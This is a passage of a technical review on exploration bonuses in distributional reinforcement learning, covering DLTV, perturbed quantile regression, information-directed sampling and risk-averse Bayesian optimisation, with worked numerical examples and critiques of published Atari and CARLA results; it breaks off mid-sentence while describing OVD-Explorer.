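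## Exploring with a decaying bonus for upside variance

The bonuses behind those regret bounds need a count for every state and action, which is impractical for an agent that plays from screen images. Mavrin and colleagues avoid counting. Their method, decaying left-truncated variance (DLTV), takes its exploration bonus from the return distribution that a single QR-DQN critic learns anyway, so it needs neither a density model nor an ensemble. It also takes no random actions. At step t the agent picks

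$$a^*=\arg\max_a\Big\{\mathbb{E}[Z(s,a)]+c_t\,\sigma_+(s,a)\Big\},\qquad c_t=c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{t}}$$

where σ₊ measures the spread of the quantiles above the median and c is a constant. The spread alone is a poor guide to what the agent doesn't know, and the shrinking multiplier is meant to compensate for that.

### Noise mistaken for ignorance

The spread of a single critic combines noise with uncertainty from limited data, and more data removes only the uncertainty. Mavrin and colleagues used a ten-armed bandit to show the problem with basing a bonus on this spread. They drew each arm's mean reward from a standard normal distribution, then gave the best arm a standard deviation of 1 and the other nine a standard deviation of 5. An agent that adds a constant multiple of the learned standard deviation to the mean keeps choosing noisy arms and performs badly.

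More data cannot help. Among ten such draws, the highest mean exceeds the second highest by 0.54 on average. A bonus of c standard deviations gives every noisy arm 4c more than the best arm, so if c is above about 0.13, even an agent that knows all ten distributions exactly will pick a wrong arm in a typical run.

With the decaying multiplier, the agent did much better in the same bandit. The agent now stops preferring noise once the multiplier drops below 0.13, which takes about 320 pulls if c is 1 and about two million if c is 50, the value Mavrin and colleagues used for Atari games. So c has to suit the scale of the rewards and the length of training.

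### Which half of the distribution counts

The name of the method is confusing. "Left-truncated" means that the formula drops the left part of the distribution, where the low returns are, and keeps the upper part. (A footnote in the paper defines the terms the other way round, but the main text and the formula agree with each other.) With N quantile values θ₁ to θ_N in ascending order, the spread is

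$$\sigma_+^2=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=N/2}^{N}\big(\theta_i-\theta_{N/2}\big)^2$$

Mavrin and colleagues measure upside variance from the median because extreme values affect the median less than the mean. They argue that the upper tail matters more for optimism, which concerns how good an action might turn out to be. The choice between the upper and lower halves of the distribution matters in practice because the distributions QR-DQN learned in Pong were mostly asymmetric, even when the agent was close to the maximum score.

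The earlier risky action returns 0 with probability 0.2 and 10 otherwise. Its mirror image is a lottery that returns 10 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. Both have a standard deviation of 4, so a bonus based on the full variance would be the same for each. But the risky action's median is 10, its highest possible return, so its σ₊ is 0, while the lottery's σ₊ is 3.16. With c = 50, an agent that knew the odds exactly would prefer the lottery, whose mean is 2, to a guaranteed return of 5 until about step 28,500.

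This is a problem for a risk-averse agent because the bonus ignores the part of the distribution where the agent's most important uncertainty lies. The σ₊ of the risky action is 0 for every p below one half. Once the critic has learned the two possible payoffs, the bonus therefore gives the agent no reason to find out whether p is 0.05 or 0.2, even though p determines the CVaR.

To support truncation, Mavrin and colleagues ran a second bandit with skewed rewards based on the log-normal distribution. They describe the best arm as having its long tail below the mean and the other arms as having theirs above it. They report that the truncated bonus did significantly better than the full-variance bonus on this bandit, and slightly better on a symmetric version with normal rewards.

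The first result is hard to reconcile with the formula. All the arms have the same full standard deviation, 2.16, so a bonus based on it favours none of them once the agent has learned the distributions. The truncated spread is 0.27 for the best arm and 1.57 for the others, so the truncated bonus should favour the wrong arms. The result would make sense if the best arm had the long upper tail, or if the bonus were computed from the lower half, so the description may contain an error. The slight advantage in the symmetric case could come from a smaller bonus, because σ₊ is half the standard deviation for normal rewards.

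### A clock instead of a count

The multiplier comes from the theory of quantile regression, where the error of an estimated quantile shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, with n the number of samples of one action. DLTV replaces n with t, the number of steps since training began. This is harmless if the agent tries every action at a steady rate, because n then grows in proportion to t.

In a task with many states, an agent can train for a long time and still know little about some of them. With c = 50, the multiplier is about 1.5 at 10,000 steps, 0.19 at one million and 0.06 at ten million. A room that the agent first enters at step one million therefore gets about an eighth of the bonus it would have had at step 10,000 for the same spread, although the agent knows just as little about it. The usual bandit bonus is instead proportional to √(ln t/N), where N is the number of times the agent has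 tried the action, so it stays large for a rarely tried action and grows slowly until the agent tries it again.

The bonus also affects learning. In the published algorithm, the critic's training target uses the next action with the highest mean plus bonus. Unlike the optimistic shift of Keramati and colleagues, the target does not include the bonus, so updates carry only the learned spread back to earlier states. As the multiplier approaches zero, the target becomes that of ordinary QR-DQN, and the critic learns the returns of an agent that maximises the mean. DLTV is therefore optimistic during training, when its bonus reflects a mixture of ignorance and noise, and risk-neutral afterwards.

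### One game behind the Atari average

Mavrin and colleagues trained DLTV on 49 Atari games, with three runs of 40 million frames (ten million decisions) per game. DLTV's average gain over QR-DQN was 483%, measured by the reward accumulated over all of training. It was ahead in 12 of 14 games that they classed as hard. On Venture, they also tried a constant multiplier, which performed significantly worse, so the decay matters there. They did not report that comparison for other games.

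In *Pitfall of Optimism*, Cho, Han and colleagues (2023) traced most of the 483% average gain to one game, Venture. QR-DQN scores almost nothing in Venture, so the relative gain there was about 22,700%, which adds 463 percentage points to the average. The average gain over the other 48 games is about 20%.

Cho and colleagues also converted the results to human-normalised scores, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player. On this scale, the comparison depends on which version of QR-DQN serves as the baseline:

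| Agent, 49 games at 40 million frames | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN, as run for an earlier paper | 463% | 78% |
| QR-DQN, DQN Zoo implementation | 505% | 121% |
| DLTV | 604% | 110% |

DLTV has the highest mean, but its median is below that of the better QR-DQN implementation. The DLTV figures are reconstructions, because Mavrin and colleagues published only relative gains. Venture is still a success, since random exploration finds almost no reward in that game. The 20% figure is more useful as evidence that the bonus helps in games generally.

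### Driving by a low quantile

The only test with a risk-averse element took place in CARLA, a 3D driving simulator. The agent had seven actions and had to follow a predefined route to a goal. It lost one point for any infraction, such as a collision or driving in the opposite lane, and earned a small reward for progress. DLTV learned significantly faster than DQN and QR-DQN.

Mavrin and colleagues then drove the trained model for 1,000 episodes in two ways, choosing the action with the highest mean or the one with the highest 10% quantile. They reported average distances between infractions. Dividing the total distance, 104.69 km for the quantile and 98.66 km for the mean, by these averages gives the approximate number of events:

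| Infraction | Km between events, 10% quantile | Km between events, mean | Events, 10% quantile | Events, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 52.33 | 16.41 | 2 | 6 |
| Collision with a car | 0.70 | 1.53 | 150 | 64 |
| Collision with a static object | None occurred | 3.54 | 0 | 28 |
| Driving in the opposite lane | 4.55 | 1.35 | 23 | 73 |

The large apparent improvement for pedestrians is based on only eight collisions. If the two policies were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur more than a quarter of the time. The other differences are much larger. The cautious policy avoided static objects and mostly stayed out of the opposite lane, but it hit cars more than twice as often. Those collisions were about half as severe, with an average impact of 497 compared with 1,079 in the simulator's units.

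Mavrin and colleagues conclude that the quantile policy improves safety on almost every measure, but it had more collisions in total (about 152 against 98) and slightly more infractions of all kinds (175 against 171), although the summed impact of its collisions was about 11% lower. The reward partly explains this. Every infraction reduces the reward by one point, so the return distribution contains no information about severity, and a policy based on its lower tail does not favour gentle collisions over violent ones.

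The critic's estimates also don't match the cautious driver's policy. The critic learned to estimate returns for an agent that chooses by the mean at every later step (apart from the bonus), but the cautious driver always chooses by the 10% quantile. An agent trained for a risk-averse objective would not have this mismatch. Its exploration would also serve that objective, whereas the CARLA data came from an agent seeking a high mean and upside spread.

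### Randomising the attitude to risk

Cho and colleagues argue that the decay does not solve the problem it was designed for. If two actions have similar means but different noise, an agent that is only exploring should try them about equally often. A bonus for return spread favours the noisier one at every step, so the agent collects too little data on the other. They call this a one-sided tendency on risk, which a consistently pessimistic rule would also produce.

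Cho and colleagues tested this on a chain of five states. The agent starts in the middle and can move left, move right or do nothing. The left end gives a reward of about 10, while the right end gives about 5 or 13 with equal probability, for an average of 9. DLTV learned the distribution for the right end accurately but not the one for the left end, because it went there too rarely. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the bonus decaying over time. When the agent began to see other actions, at around 20,000 steps, the bonus multiplier had fallen so far that the agent was already exploiting what it knew.

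The formula suggests a different cause. With a discount factor of 0.9, the means of the two ends, seen from the starting state, are 8.1 and 7.29, a gap of 0.81. The right end has a σ₊ of about 3.2 if the critic places the median near the lower payoff. With c = 50, the multiplier at step 20,000 is still 1.1, which gives the right end a bonus of about 3.6. The agent would keep preferring that end until around step 530,000, even with perfect knowledge of both distributions. Because all states share one decay schedule, a larger c would prolong this preference for noise, while a smaller one would leave less of a bonus for states that the agent reaches late.

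A simple variant supports this reading. Cho and colleagues multiplied DLTV's bonus by a new draw from a standard normal distribution at each decision, so that spread counts against an action as often as in its favour. The bonus in this variant, p-DLTV, decays on the same schedule. The table shows how many times each method moved left, the best action, as Cho and colleagues widened the gap between the two payoffs at the right end while keeping their average at 9.

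| Payoffs at the right end | QR-DQN, random exploration | DLTV | p-DLTV | PQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or 10 | 12,293 | 9,997 | 14,344 | 14,546 |
| 5 or 13 | 12,108 | 9,251 | 15,507 | 15,142 |
| 1 or 17 | 11,619 | 7,257 | 13,404 | 14,354 |

DLTV did worse than random exploration in every row, and its count fell as the noise increased. Since p-DLTV did well with the same decay schedule, the direction of the bonus seems to be the main reason DLTV did poorly.

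The last column is their main method, perturbed quantile regression (PQR), which has no bonus at all. For each decision it works as follows:

1. Draw random weights for the quantiles from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of non-negative numbers that add up to one.
2. Mix these weights with equal weights. The mixture starts out heavily random and moves toward equal weights as training proceeds.
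3. Compute the weighted average of each action's quantiles, using the same weights for all actions, and pick the action with the highest result.
4. Train the critic toward the unweighted distribution of that action.

Cho and colleagues' setting concentrates the random weights on roughly ten of the 200 quantiles. The agent is cautious for that decision if these quantiles happen to be low and adventurous if they are high. It never chooses an action that is worse than another at every quantile, whereas random exploration would keep trying it. With the risky action at p = 0.2 and the safe action that returns 5, the agent picks the safe one only when more than half of the weight falls on the lowest fifth of the quantiles. The weighted average also stays within the range of the quantiles, which makes the method less sensitive to its starting constant than one with a bonus that can exceed the returns.

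PQR's learned mean returns provably converge to those of the best risk-neutral policy if the permitted gaps between the weighted and the ordinary average have a finite sum over all of training. The method therefore shrinks the random part in proportion to t^(−1.001), which only just meets the condition, whereas √(ln t/t) shrinks too slowly to meet it. Cho and colleagues emphasise that the objective stays risk-neutral throughout, even though the agent samples cautious and adventurous attitudes to explore.

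In an ablation on Pong, only PQR's schedule reliably reached the maximum score. A version that always put the extra weight on the highest quantile learned quickly at first but levelled off below the maximum. On LunarLander, a simulated landing with noisy engines and a large penalty for crashing, both randomised methods outperformed QR-DQN and DLTV.

The main Atari comparison covers 55 games at 50 million frames. PQR had a mean human-normalised score of 1,121%, against 559% for QR-DQN, and it won 39 of the 55 games. But this mean has the same weakness as DLTV's, because two games, Video Pinball and Berzerk, account for the whole difference. The median was 124% for PQR and 118% for QR-DQN. When the simulator repeated the previous action at random a quarter of the time, which makes the games noisier, the medians were 123% and 93%. That larger gap fits the claim that a randomised criterion copes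 better with noise, although QR-DQN used only random exploration in this comparison.

### Improving the estimate of spread

Other work keeps DLTV's bonus and tries to measure the spread more accurately. In *Variance Control for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) point out that estimated quantiles are least reliable in the tails, because few samples land there. DLTV's bonus gives these errors a lot of weight because it squares the distance of the top quantiles from the median. Kuang and colleagues also note that the truncation has no theoretical guarantee.

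Their alternative fits a curve to all the quantiles at once. For a normal distribution, the τ-quantile is exactly

$$q(\tau)=\mu+\sigma z_\tau$$

where μ is the mean, σ the standard deviation and z_τ the same quantile of the standard normal distribution. A plot of the learned quantiles against z_τ would then be a straight line with slope σ. Kuang and colleagues add terms for skewness and for the heaviness of the tails, and fit the curve by weighted least squares, giving less weight to the lowest and highest tenth of the quantiles. In three Atari games that are hard to explore, this variance estimate led to significantly more efficient exploration than DLTV's own. It describes the spread of the whole distribution rather than its upper half, so in these games truncation was not essential. But a more accurate estimate of the total spread still does not separate ignorance from noise. Once the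 critic has learned the distribution, it is simply a more accurate bonus for noise.

Recent evidence also casts doubt on how well a learned spread reflects noise. In *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, Prasad (2026) compared the return distributions learned by QR-DQN, C51 and implicit quantile networks with the real ones, estimated by saving a simulator state, restarting from it many times and recording the returns. Prasad looked for decisions where the critic implied a trade-off between the two best actions, with neither better at every quantile. These are the decisions in which a risk-averse agent might not choose the action with the highest mean.

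Across 33 training runs on the simplified MinAtar games, the real returns refuted 40–95% of the strongest implied trade-offs and confirmed almost none. The audit could detect real risk, since it confirmed 96–100% of the trade-offs in test cases built to contain them. In the states with the strongest implied trade-offs, the results of choosing actions by the learned CVaR ranged from beneficial to significantly worse than chance. Ensembles, risk-sensitive training and recalibration did not fix the problem.

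Spread that does not match real noise may come from incomplete learning, in which case it could still usefully guide DLTV's exploration. The cautious driver in CARLA, however, relied on the 10% quantile to describe real danger. Prasad recommends checking such estimates against actual outcomes at the decisions where an agent uses them. Mavrin and colleagues compared only the driving results, not the quantiles.

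## Exploring by weighing regret against information

The bonus of Mavrin and colleagues draws an agent toward noisy actions, whereas information-directed sampling (IDS) steers it away from them because the agent learns little from a noisy result. The objective of IDS is still the average reward, although avoiding noisy actions can look like risk aversion.

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, introduced the rule for bandits. Their agent holds a posterior over possible environments and computes two numbers for each action. Δ is the reward it expects to lose by not taking the best action, and g is the expected reduction in its uncertainty about which action is best. The agent then chooses the probabilities π of taking each action so as to minimise

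$$\Psi(\pi)=\frac{\Delta(\pi)^2}{g(\pi)}$$

This ratio is the squared regret the agent pays per unit of information. The best π never needs more than two actions.

Russo and Van Roy illustrate the advantage with K ordinary actions, one of which gives a reward of 1 while the rest give 0, and an extra action that gives 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the winning action. The extra action is never the best choice, so optimistic agents and agents that use Thompson sampling never take it. They try the ordinary actions one by one, and their expected regret grows in proportion to K. An agent that uses IDS takes the extra action once, learns θ from the reward, and then always chooses the winning action.

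Another of their examples shows why the rule needs randomness. One action gives a reward of 1 with a known probability of 1/2. The other gives the same reward with probability either 3/4 or 1/4, and the agent believes there is a 10% chance that it is 3/4. If a deterministic rule picks the known action under these beliefs, the agent learns nothing, its beliefs stay the same, and it picks that action forever. Minimising the ratio gives the unknown action a 12.5% chance of being picked, so the agent eventually learns which reward probability is correct.

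The type of information g measures also matters. If g measured information about the whole environment, the agent could keep studying details that don't affect its decision. In Russo and Van Roy's example, a shop can display every product at once. Displaying everything is always best, but an agent that values all information would withhold the customer's favourite to learn the second favourite.

### Noisy and quiet actions

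Kirschner and Krause (2018), in *Information Directed Sampling and Bandits with Heteroscedastic Noise*, adapted the rule to actions with different noise levels. They start from a bandit in which every action comes in two versions with the same mean reward, one quiet and one noisy. The quiet version is more informative, but neither an upper-confidence rule, which picks the action with the highest plausible mean, nor Thompson sampling favors either version.

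Their version replaces the posterior with confidence intervals. Let μ(a) be the estimated mean of action a, σ(a) its epistemic standard deviation, ρ(a) the standard deviation of the noise, and λ the width of the interval in units of σ. The regret estimate and the information gain are

$$\hat\Delta(a)=\max_{a'}\big[\mu(a')+\lambda\sigma(a')\big]-\big[\mu(a)-\lambda\sigma(a)\big],\qquad I(a)=\log\Big(1+\frac{\sigma(a)^2}{\rho(a)^2}\Big)$$

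The regret estimate compares the best plausible value of any action with the worst plausible value of the action being scored. If rewards and beliefs are Gaussian, the information gain is twice the mutual information between the next reward and the unknown reward function. A simplified, deterministic version takes the action with the smallest ratio of squared regret estimate to information gain, Δ̂²/I. It doesn't get stuck on the known action in the example above, because that action has zero information gain and a positive regret estimate while the other action might still be better.

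The regret bound for the deterministic version has a short proof. The regret at each step is the square root of the ratio times the information gain. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, total regret over T steps is therefore at most

$$R_T\le\sqrt{\gamma_T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Psi_t}$$

where γ_T is the most information the agent can gain in T steps. For the action that an upper-confidence rule would pick, the regret estimate is 2λσ. Once the information gain is below 1, it is at least σ²/(2ρ²), so the ratio for that action is at most 8λ²ρ². The agent picks the action with the lowest ratio, so its own ratio can't be higher. The regret is therefore of order

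$$\bar\rho\,\lambda_T\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$$

where λ_T is the interval width at step T and ρ̄ is the highest noise level among the upper-confidence choices along the way, counting only the quietest where several tie. In the bandit with duplicated actions, the bound depends on the noise of the quiet copies. If the noisy copies have ten times the standard deviation, a bound based on the noisiest action is ten times larger. For a linear reward function with d unknown parameters, regret grows like d√T, apart from logarithms. All these bounds concern the mean reward, and Kirschner and Krause assume that the agent knows the noise levels.

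The rule was tested on random linear problems with 30 actions, with results averaged over 500 runs. When noise differed between actions, a variant that measures information about the upper-confidence action had lower regret than upper-confidence rules, including one that gives noisy observations less weight. When all actions were equally noisy, the randomised rule with the gain I(a) explored too much, probably because I(a) rewards learning about the reward function everywhere, as in the shop example.

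### One choice at two stages of learning

Suppose a quiet action has an estimated mean of 0.9 and a noise variance of 0.25, and a noisy action has a mean of 1.0 and a noise variance of 1.75. Let λ be 1, and let the agent be equally unsure about both means.

| | Quiet, σ = 0.3 | Noisy, σ = 0.3 | Quiet, σ = 0.01 | Noisy, σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest plausible mean | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.91 | 1.01 |
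| Regret estimate | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Information gain | 0.31 | 0.050 | 0.00040 | 0.000057 |
| Squared regret / information | 1.6 | 7.2 | 36 | 7.0 |

Early in learning, an upper-confidence rule would take the noisy action, but the agent picks the quiet one because the regret estimates are similar and a trial of the quiet action yields six times as much information. When σ falls to about 0.03, the agent switches to the noisy action because its mean is higher. As σ shrinks, the noisy action's ratio approaches 4λ²ρ², which is 7 here, while the quiet action's ratio grows without limit. The preference for the quiet action would last only if the two means were equal.

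A risk-averse agent would never switch. If the returns are normally distributed, the CVaR at α = 0.25 is 0.26 for the quiet action and −0.68 for the noisy one, and learning does not change these values.

In practice, σ rarely stays equal for both actions. Suppose the agent learns about each action separately, σ starts at 0.3 for both, and the estimated means happen not to change. The agent then tries the quiet action 27 times before it first tries the noisy one, whereas an upper-confidence rule tries the noisy action 25 times before the quiet one. After n trials of an action, σ² is roughly ρ²/n, so the information gain is about log(1 + 1/n) regardless of the noise level. Noise therefore lowers an action's information gain mainly while the agent has little data on it, or when the agent can learn about the action by trying a quieter, related one.

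### The version for deep reinforcement learning

Nikolov and colleagues brought the deterministic rule to Atari games, where the agent must estimate both σ² and ρ² with neural networks. For σ² they used Bootstrapped DQN, which adds ten output heads to the image-processing layers of DQN. Each head estimates the mean return of every action. All heads train on the same data, but start from different random weights and learn from their own targets. The variance across heads is the estimate of σ². Bootstrapped DQN itself explores by picking a head at random and following it, which approximates Thompson sampling.

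For ρ², Nikolov and colleagues added a C51 head and used the variance of its return distribution. Return variances differ greatly between games, so they divided each action's variance by the average over all actions in the same state:

$$\rho(s,a)^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(Z(s,a)\big)}{\epsilon_1+\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a'}\mathrm{Var}\big(Z(s,a')\big)}$$

Here |A| is the number of actions, and ε₁ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The normalised variances average 1 in every state, as in the example above, so the agent reacts only to differences in noise between actions. It treats a state where all actions are equally noisy the same as one where all have equally little noise. Nikolov and colleagues also keep ρ² at or above 0.25, because an action that appears to have no noise would offer unlimited information and the agent might fixate on it. Removing this floor changed the mean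 score by only 23 percentage points.

Their agent used λ = 0.1, so it avoids noise less strongly than in the example. With this λ, the regret estimates at σ = 0.3 are 0.16 for the quiet action and 0.06 for the noisy one, and the ratios are 0.083 and 0.072. The agent already chooses the noisy action in the first stage, and it prefers the quiet one only while σ is above about 0.35.

Nikolov and colleagues suggest making the rule sensitive to risk by having the agent minimise Δ̂² − βI instead of dividing Δ̂² by I, where β sets the value of information. They found that this improved scores in several games. But whatever β is, the information term disappears as σ goes to zero, so the agent still ends up choosing the highest mean. *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, a 2025 primer, also describes a parameter that shifts the balance between regret and information. Such parameters change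 how much the agent explores but don't change which returns it finally prefers.

### What the Atari scores isolate

The table gives human-normalised scores from 55 games, with 200 million frames of training each.

| Agent | Mean | Median | Main feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C51-IDS | 1,058% | 253% | IDS with estimated noise |
| IQN | 1,048% | 218% | Implicit quantile network |
| DQN-IDS | 757% | 187% | IDS with constant noise |
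| Bootstrapped DQN | 553% | 139% | Follows a randomly chosen head |

These scores date from 2018 and are now mainly of historical interest, but they still help to explain the method. DQN-IDS has the same network as Bootstrapped DQN and ignores differences in noise, so its lead of about 200 points in mean score suggests that weighing regret against information explores better than following a random head. Exploration may not account for the whole lead, though, because the two agents also used different optimisers (the procedures that adjust a network's weights).

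C51-IDS differs from DQN-IDS mainly in how it estimates noise. Nikolov and colleagues kept the C51 head from training the shared layers, so the agent could not benefit from the better image features that distributional training often produces. Four games (Asterix, Gopher, James Bond and Assault) account for almost nine tenths of the gain in the mean. But the median also rose, from 187% to 253%, and C51-IDS scored higher in 34 games, lower in 15 and the same in six. Estimating the noise therefore seems to help in many games, though neither version scored in Montezuma's Revenge, a standard test of hard exploration.

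The noise estimate is harder to interpret. Atari games contain little randomness, so the spread that C51 learns probably comes largely from training targets that shift as the policy changes. Avoiding actions with unstable targets may help learning, but it has little to do with avoiding danger.

The lead over IQN is weak evidence that IDS performs better. Their mean scores are nearly equal, and the IQN scores come from a single training run per game, while the IDS scores are averages over three runs. Each agent's score is also the best of its periodic evaluations during training, which favours agents whose performance fluctuates.

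### Avoiding noise because it is a risk

In Bayesian optimisation, some methods avoid noise permanently. Bayesian optimisation looks for the best input to an expensive function, such as the settings of a machine, by fitting a statistical model to the results so far. Makarova, Usmanova and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-averse Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization*, gave the search a mean-variance objective, here written with a weight w:

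$$\mathrm{MV}(x)=f(x)-w\,\rho(x)^2$$

Here f(x) is the mean result for input x and ρ(x)² is its noise variance, both unknown in advance. Their algorithm, RAHBO, tests each chosen input several times to estimate both, then picks the next input by maximizing the highest plausible mean minus w times the lowest plausible variance. It is therefore optimistic about both the mean and the variance, but still penalizes noisy inputs. This is the combined rule with variance in place of CVaR. Makarova and colleagues proved that, under smoothness assumptions, the average regret in this objective goes to zero.

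Given the quiet and noisy actions from the two-stage example, RAHBO would settle on the quiet one for any w above 0.067, because the penalty remains after the agent has learned both distributions. Makarova and colleagues compared RAHBO with a standard upper-confidence search on a function with three equally high peaks and different noise at each. The standard search tested the noisiest peak most often, probably because a noisy peak stays uncertain for longer and so keeps its exploration bonus. RAHBO favoured the quietest peak. It also gives noisy measurements less weight when it fits its model.

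*Efficient Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization for Risk-Aware AutoRL* (Che, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to the settings of reinforcement learning algorithms. The noise is the variation between training runs with the same settings, so the aim is to find settings that reliably produce a good agent. The agent still maximises its average return. RAHBO repeats every setting a fixed number of times, which is wasteful when each repeat is a full training run. The new version, ERAHBO, stops repeating a setting once that setting's optimistic score is no higher than the pessimistic score of the best setting so far, or after 20 runs.

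Across 19 combinations of algorithm and task, ERAHBO had the best average rank of four methods, at 1.79. RAHBO averaged 2.37 with two repeats and 2.42 with 20, and a risk-neutral search averaged 3.42. ERAHBO's lead was statistically significant over the risk-neutral search and over RAHBO with 20 repeats, but not over RAHBO with two. The regret proof covers varying numbers of repeats but does not fully cover ERAHBO's stopping rule.

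Variance is a crude measure of risk because it also penalises good surprises. An action that pays 5 or 50 with equal probability is never worse than one that always pays 5. But with w = 1, its mean-variance score is 27.5 − 506.25, or about −479, so RAHBO would choose the sure 5. CVaR avoids this mistake. The weight w also depends on the scale of the rewards. Che and colleagues acknowledge that their objective does not directly target rare bad outcomes.

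Other Bayesian optimisation methods use CVaR itself. In *Bayesian Optimization of Risk Measures*, Cakmak, Astudillo and colleagues (2020) model the result as a function of the chosen design and a random condition, such as the state of the market for an investment portfolio. They use the implied uncertainty about the result's CVaR to decide what to evaluate next.

CV-UCB, which Nguyen and others proposed in 2021, uses a similar setup. *Bayesian Optimization of CVaR with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2026) describes its two steps. CV-UCB first picks the design with the most favourable plausible CVaR, then evaluates that design under a condition where the function is at least as uncertain as the design's CVaR. The second step gathers information relevant to the objective, but the method never weighs this information against regret. Both methods also let the experimenter choose the random condition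 during the search. A simulator may allow this, but an agent in the real world can't control that condition.

### What a CVaR version would need

An information-directed agent that maximises CVaR must estimate both regret and information gain in terms of CVaR. If only the regret used CVaR, the earlier pair of critics, which agreed on a mean of 7.5 but put the CVaR at 0 and 5, would give σ² = 0, so the action's estimated information gain would be zero.

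The agent can estimate regret using the mean and standard deviation of the critics' CVaRs in place of μ and σ, but every member of the ensemble would have to be a distributional critic. C51-IDS can't do this because its ten bootstrapped heads predict only means and it has only one distributional head.

The information gain also needs the noise with which a single return measures CVaR. This follows from the definition of CVaR with a threshold ν. If ν is the α-quantile, the quantity ν − (ν − Z)⁺/α has the CVaR as its mean, so each return Z acts as one noisy measurement of it. The variance of this measurement is

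$$\rho_\alpha^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big((\nu-Z)^+\big)}{\alpha^2}$$

The earlier risky action returns 0 with probability 0.2 and 10 otherwise. At α = 0.25, the threshold is 10, so a return of 10 counts as 10 and a return of 0 counts as −30. The average of these values is 2, the action's CVaR. Their variance is 256, compared with 16 for the ordinary return, so a single trial gives far less information about the CVaR than about the mean. Differences between returns above the threshold add no noise, since they do not affect CVaR.

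With these changes, the agent no longer switches actions in the two-stage example. Suppose the returns are normally distributed, α is 0.25, and the agent's uncertainty about each CVaR is 0.3 in the first stage and 0.01 in the second. In the first stage, the ratio is 2.2 for the quiet action and 96 for the noisy one. In the second, the ratios are 2.0 and about 33,000. The agent chooses the quiet action both times, first because it is more informative and has the higher CVaR, and then almost entirely because of its higher CVaR.

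The theory looks promising, at least for bandits. If returns lie between 0 and 1, ρ_α² is at most 1/α, because a return falls below the α-quantile with probability at most α. In a regret bound like that of Kirschner and Krause, the noise would then contribute a factor of 1/√α, which matches the best possible dependence on α. A proof would need confidence intervals that scale with this variance, even though the agent must estimate both it and the threshold. In multi-step tasks, the agent would also need a residual budget.

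No published method appears to define both regret and information on CVaR, though some recent work comes close. *Beyond Expected Values* (2026) studies a planning method for CVaR and defines an information number, the smallest statistical divergence between an action's return distribution and any distribution whose CVaR reaches a given level. This number indicates how hard it is to rule out that the action is good enough. The paper uses it only in the analysis, and the agent explores by Thompson sampling with an added bonus.

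*Information-Directed Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Keru Chen, 2026) considers an agent that starts from a fixed dataset and then continues to learn by acting, and it lets the designer choose what the agent should gain information about. The designer could choose the policy with the highest CVaR, but the definition of regret would also have to change. As in the example of Russo and Van Roy, the agent can choose an inferior but informative action that Thompson sampling never takes. Information-directed sampling has also spread to other problems, including learning from human preferences in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling* (2025).

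Two other papers combine CVaR and regret for different purposes. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* defines regret with a CVaR over the agent's beliefs about the mean reward, which penalises uncertainty about that mean rather than noise in the rewards. *Lower bounds for Bayesian CVaR in interactive problems with local differential privacy* (2026) takes the CVaR of the total regret, which measures how badly learning can go in the worst cases. For K actions, T rounds and normal noise with standard deviation σ, the average regret over the worst α share of cases is at least of order σ√(KT ln(1/α)) once T is large. An agent that kept this quantity low would learn reliably, but it would still learn to take the action with the highest mean.

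## Rules for continuous control that seek the unknown and avoid noise

Most of the rules so far score every available action and take the best. This fails for a robot that can apply any force at each joint. Even if the forces are discretised to ten levels per joint, a robot with eight joints has 100 million possible combinations. In *OVD-Explorer*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested information-directed sampling with discretised actions on Ant, a four-legged robot in the MuJoCo physics simulator. It scored about 500, while their own method for continuous actions scored about 7,400.

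In actor-critic methods, a policy network, the actor, outputs an action directly, so there is no need to list the actions. Training improves the actor using the gradient of the critic's estimate with respect to the action. Many of these methods can also train a target policy for later use on data that a separate behaviour policy collected. This suits the combined rule, because the target policy can maximise CVaR while the behaviour policy explores optimistically. Most of the methods below do only part of this.

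### What OVD-Explorer measures

OVD-Explorer changes only the behaviour policy. It builds on distributional soft actor-critic (DSAC), which has two distributional critics. It uses their estimates to compute an action's mean return μ, epistemic standard deviation σₑ and aleatoric standard deviation σₐ, following the quantile-by-quantile split of Clements and colleagues. It forms two normal distributions with the same variance σₐ². The optimistic one has mean μ + βσₑ and the pessimistic one has mean μ − βσₑ, with β set to 3.2. A second version builds the pessimistic distribution from the lower of the two critics' estimates at each quantile.

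Liu and colleagues define a policy's exploration ability as the mutual information between its choice of action and the optimistic return distribution, added up over all actions. To approximate this, they ask how the probability of an action should change if the agent learned an upper bound z̄ on its return. Their answer is to multiply the probability by P/C, where P is the chance that a return from the pessimistic distribution falls below z̄ and C is a constant, 0.5 in the experiments. The exploration ability is then approximately

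$$F^{\pi}(s)\approx\frac1C\,\mathbb{E}\Big[P\log\frac PC\Big]$$

where the expectation is over actions from the policy and upper bounds from the optimistic distribution. If z̄ is the mean of the optimistic distribution, P has a simple form:

$$P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{(\mu+\beta\sigma_e)-(\mu-\beta\sigma_e)}{\sigma_a}\right)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{2\beta\sigma_e}{\sigma_a}\right)$$

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The mean return cancels out, so the score depends only on the ratio of ignorance to noise, much like the information gain in information-directed sampling.

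The earlier quiet and noisy actions have noise variances of 0.25 and 1.75. When σₑ is 0.3 for both, P is almost 1 for the quiet action and 0.93 for the noisy one. When σₑ falls to 0.01, P drops to 0.55 and 0.52, and both values approach 0.5 as the agent learns more. Liu and colleagues expect the agent to avoid noise more later in training, once its critics have learned where the noise is. This can happen for a while, but the preference for quiet actions disappears when there is nothing left to learn.

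### From the score to an action

Finding the policy with the highest score is intractable when actions are continuous, so OVD-Explorer takes one gradient step from the action that the target policy prefers. If μ_φ is the target policy's mean action and η the step size, the behaviour policy has the same spread and the mean

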